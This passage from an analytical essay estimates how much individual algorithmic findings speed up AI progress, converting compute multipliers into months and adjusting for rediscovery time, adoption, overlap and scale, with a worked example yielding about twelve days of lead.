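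Results from small tiers can also be misleading because small runs need less data. Beam's final run used 8.4 trillion tokens of code from a collection of 3.6 trillion, so it saw the average token about 2.3 times. A test model trained on 1% as much text would need only 84 billion tokens of code and could use each one only once. A strict filter would then look better than it should, as it probably did in Patel and Han's small runs. Reflection's solution, data-limited subsampling, shrinks the available text in proportion to the training length. Here, the small model would get about 36 billion tokens of code and see each one about 2.3 times on average.

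### Compute multipliers inside a laboratory

In a January 2025 essay on export controls and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Dario Amodei describes compute multipliers in terms of money. With a 2x multiplier, a developer can reach the same test score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He counts both better architectures and more efficient use of hardware, so his multipliers resemble speedrun times more than FLOP ratios.

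The gains in the public ledgers fall in the lower part of Amodei's range. Reflection's 1.35x and 1.1x, and NESTOR's 1.13x to 1.29x, are close to the 1.2x that he calls frequent. No single speedrun record in the table reaches the 2x that he says companies sometimes find, and no gain in these ledgers is close to the 10x that he calls rare. These results are consistent with his range because the speedrun started from a transformer and Reflection from a modern recipe, and both starting points already included the largest known gains.

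Even small multipliers are valuable at this scale. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For a $30 million run, a 1.2x multiplier saves $5 million or buys a better model for the same money, so a company has good reason to keep it from competitors.

Because of this secrecy, researchers are arguing over questions that developers may already have answered. If Reflection tested Muon on its ladder before choosing AdamC, for instance, its results at several sizes would be good evidence on whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. Outsiders can't tell how often a gain in small models disappears in larger ones without the failed trials that Wang and colleagues want researchers to publish. Developers could answer that question and keep their methods secret by publishing the measured gain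 from each change at each tier without naming the change.

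## From a multiplier to months of progress

A compute-equivalent gain compares two ways of training a model. Measuring how far a finding moved AI capabilities requires comparing what happened after the finding with what would have happened without it. A 2x method may have changed almost nothing if a rival group was about to publish it, or if no large developer ever used it. The usual first step is to convert the multiplier into time. That estimate then needs correcting for how soon others would have found the method, how many developers use it, how much it overlaps with their existing methods, and how its value changes with scale.

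### Converting a multiplier into time

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of g each year. A finding with a gain of f is then worth this much average progress:

months = 12 × ln(f)/ln(g)

Two findings worth 2x each make 4x, which takes the field twice as long to achieve as 2x.

| Gain | Months at 3x a year | Months at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.0 | 0.5 |
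| 1.4x | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 2x | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 7.2x | 21.6 | 10.3 |

Published estimates of g vary even more widely than this, so the answer can easily be off by a factor of two or three before any other correction.

The last row is the transformer's gain according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and the result agrees with the paper's own figure of nearly two years of progress. At the paper's central rate, its interval for that gain corresponds to 14 to 46 months. The paper's nine-year total of 22,000x includes the transformer. Without it, the remaining gains average about 2.4x a year, and at that rate the transformer's 7.2x gain would equal 27 months of progress.

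The rate used to convert a multiplier into months should also depend on whether compute is growing. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. A 2x finding is therefore worth about 7 months of progress when compute is growing and 13 months when it is fixed at that level.

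Leading developers can also make up for a missing method with more hardware. If physical compute grows 4.5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 13.5x a year. A 2x finding is then worth 7.6 months of algorithmic progress, but a developer without it would reach the same effective compute only 3.2 months later.

### How soon someone else would have found it

If another group would have made the same finding eight months later, the finding puts the field ahead for eight months. Developers reach some capabilities early during that time, but they reach later ones roughly when they would have anyway, apart from lasting side effects such as extra investment. The essay *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* therefore advises researchers who want a large impact to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

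No published study seems to estimate how long the field would have taken to rediscover a specific machine-learning finding. The closest evidence comes from counts of simultaneous discoveries. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, for pairs of papers from the same year that shared no authors and had influenced later research in nearly the same way. Of 483,809 such pairs, 162 remained after Huang required each paper to have a few citations and a clear topic. In only four of these pairs were both papers on the same topic, and a further check confirmed just one.

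The low count could mean that machine-learning findings are rarely duplicated and would have taken a long time to rediscover. Huang instead suggests that researchers post preprints so quickly that a second group cites the first rather than finishing its own version. A rival who was two months from the same result would then not appear in the data. The low count is therefore compatible with rediscovery times of a few weeks or many years.

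Simultaneous discovery looks more common in other sciences. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), whose method Huang followed, classed 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of them the same authors had spread one discovery over several publications, which leaves 34 independent cases. In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu analyzed more than 40 million journal articles and concluded that breakthroughs generally come in multiples. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in 1936 and 1937. But Li, Lin and Wu don't estimate the typical gap between one discovery and the next, and their main data exclude conference papers, where much machine-learning research appears.

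Only informed guesses remain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) offers a "wild guess" that Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

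A critic replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and that nobody else was about to do the same, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own version. Christiano thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, so much of their disagreement was about how good the next-best method was. Another reader argued that work makes no difference if others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

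The answer also depends on what we remove from the imagined history. By 2017 researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs, so removing only the transformer paper would still leave other groups close to the same design. Removing attention as well might have delayed the field by years.

### Adoption and overlap

A method has no effect until developers use it. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Google's PaLM, a large model that used it, came out in 2022.

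Adoption should be weighted by training compute, because a method that a hundred small groups use may hardly affect the most capable models. If the leading developer already has the method privately, publishing it helps only the followers. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that companies don't have many such secrets, since open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. Followers may also lack expertise in training large models. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* judged that this shortage held back imitators of GPT-3 more than the need to discover algorithmic insights did.

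A finding saves less compute for developers who already have another fix for the same weakness. Gains measured one at a time can also multiply to more than the combined gain, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Other gains depend on a later invention. Adam saves compute in transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers, so part of Adam's value appeared only after transformers were invented.

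### Whether more compute makes findings obvious

Some findings are worth more at larger scale. Writing for Forethought in August 2026, Tillman argues that such findings become harder to overlook as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation might beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x, and researchers would notice the difference at once. Larger budgets would also justify using new methods that do little at today's scale.

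On this view, withholding a finding causes little delay while compute keeps growing. Tillman therefore doubts that the *AI 2040* proposal could slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Delay could also make the eventual discovery more abrupt, because a method worth 3x today might be worth 100x by the time someone finds it. Under a firm cap on compute, governments would have less reason to restrict research as well, because methods that need larger runs would bring less progress.

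Gundlach and colleagues emphasize the period before a finding becomes obvious. A method that matters a lot at large scale may look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers may need to use a lot of compute before they recognize its value. This is compatible with Tillman's argument, but it makes early disclosure more valuable. A developer who reports that a method works at 10^25 FLOP gives smaller competitors information they couldn't have produced themselves. If they would otherwise need ten times their present compute to notice the method, and their compute budgets grow 4.1x a year, withholding the result delays them by up to 20 months.

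Tillman's example is also extreme. Bad settings can easily double the compute a method needs, which would leave a 1,000x advantage obvious but completely hide a 1.5x advantage. More compute should make another advance as large as the transformer hard to miss, but it is much less clear that it would reveal a method whose gain rises from 1.3x to 1.5x.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute past findings needed. It cataloged 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

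| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (splits a model's training state across processors) | Negligible | 50,000 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. A limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight Nvidia H100 processors would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Many groups could have run experiments that small, which is some reason to expect quick rediscovery.

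But Barnett counts every innovation equally, so this result doesn't mean that half of all progress needed little compute. The RMSNorm paper used more than three times as much compute as the transformer paper, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate RMSNorm's gain at 1.09x. The compute totals also leave out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers under a tight limit could probably have used their compute more efficiently.

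Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total grew 2.53x a year (95% interval: 1.86x to 3.38x). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Training compute for notable models grew faster, at 4.1x a year, so experiments have been shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve.

Josephson had concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the main examples (the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention) all began in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the largest runs in 2025. A gain that grows with scale can still be discovered at small scale if it grows predictably. Careful researchers could, in principle, fit a scaling curve to each method and predict a large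 benefit even if the new method is slightly worse in every run they have the compute to do.

Greenblatt also warned that these famous advances are unrepresentative. Large single improvements are probably easier to recognize, so researchers find them earlier and in smaller experiments, and they are more likely to help across a wide range of scales. The methods that companies now keep secret may well be less predictable. This objection also weakens Tillman's argument, which relies heavily on the transformer. Barnett's catalog has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it contains only methods that succeeded well enough to be used in two leading open models.

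### From 1.4x to about twelve days

A hypothetical method with a published gain of 1.4x, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured for rotary encoding, is worth 3.7 months of progress at 3x a year. If the gain falls to 1.3x in large models, it is worth 2.9 months. If 30% of this overlaps with what developers already use, 2.0 months remain, and if the developers who adopt the method do 60% of all training, the average gain is 1.2 months. Suppose another group would have found the method after eight months. The lead then lasts for a third of the next two years and averages 0.4 months, or about 12 days, over that period.

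All of these inputs are judgments. The lower limit for the gain at scale is based on Muon, whose gain fell from 1.4x to 1.1x as models grew in Wen and colleagues' tests. The upper limit assumes that the gain grows over four orders of magnitude of compute by 9% with each tenfold increase, the rate Chen and colleagues found for their modified transformer. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

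| Factor | Low | Central | High | Average lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of progress | 10x | 3x | 2x | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| Gain in large models | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2x | 0.15 to 1.06 |
| Share left after overlap | 25% | 70% | 100% | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Share of training compute that uses it | 20% | 60% | 100% | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Time until rediscovery | 1 month | 8 months | 24 months or more | 0.05 to 1.20 |

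Rediscovery time changes the answer most, by a factor of 24, compared with about 7 for the gain in large models and 3 to 5 for each of the others. Raising the lower limit on rediscovery time from one month to two would halve its factor to 12, which is still the largest.

The lead is under an hour if every factor takes its worst value and a full year if every factor takes its best, but either extreme is very unlikely. If the factors are independent and their ranges are equally cautious, the combined range is roughly nine hours to one month. Rediscovery time then accounts for about half of the variance on a logarithmic scale, and the gain in large models for about a fifth. Even a perfect measurement of the multiplier at full scale would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.
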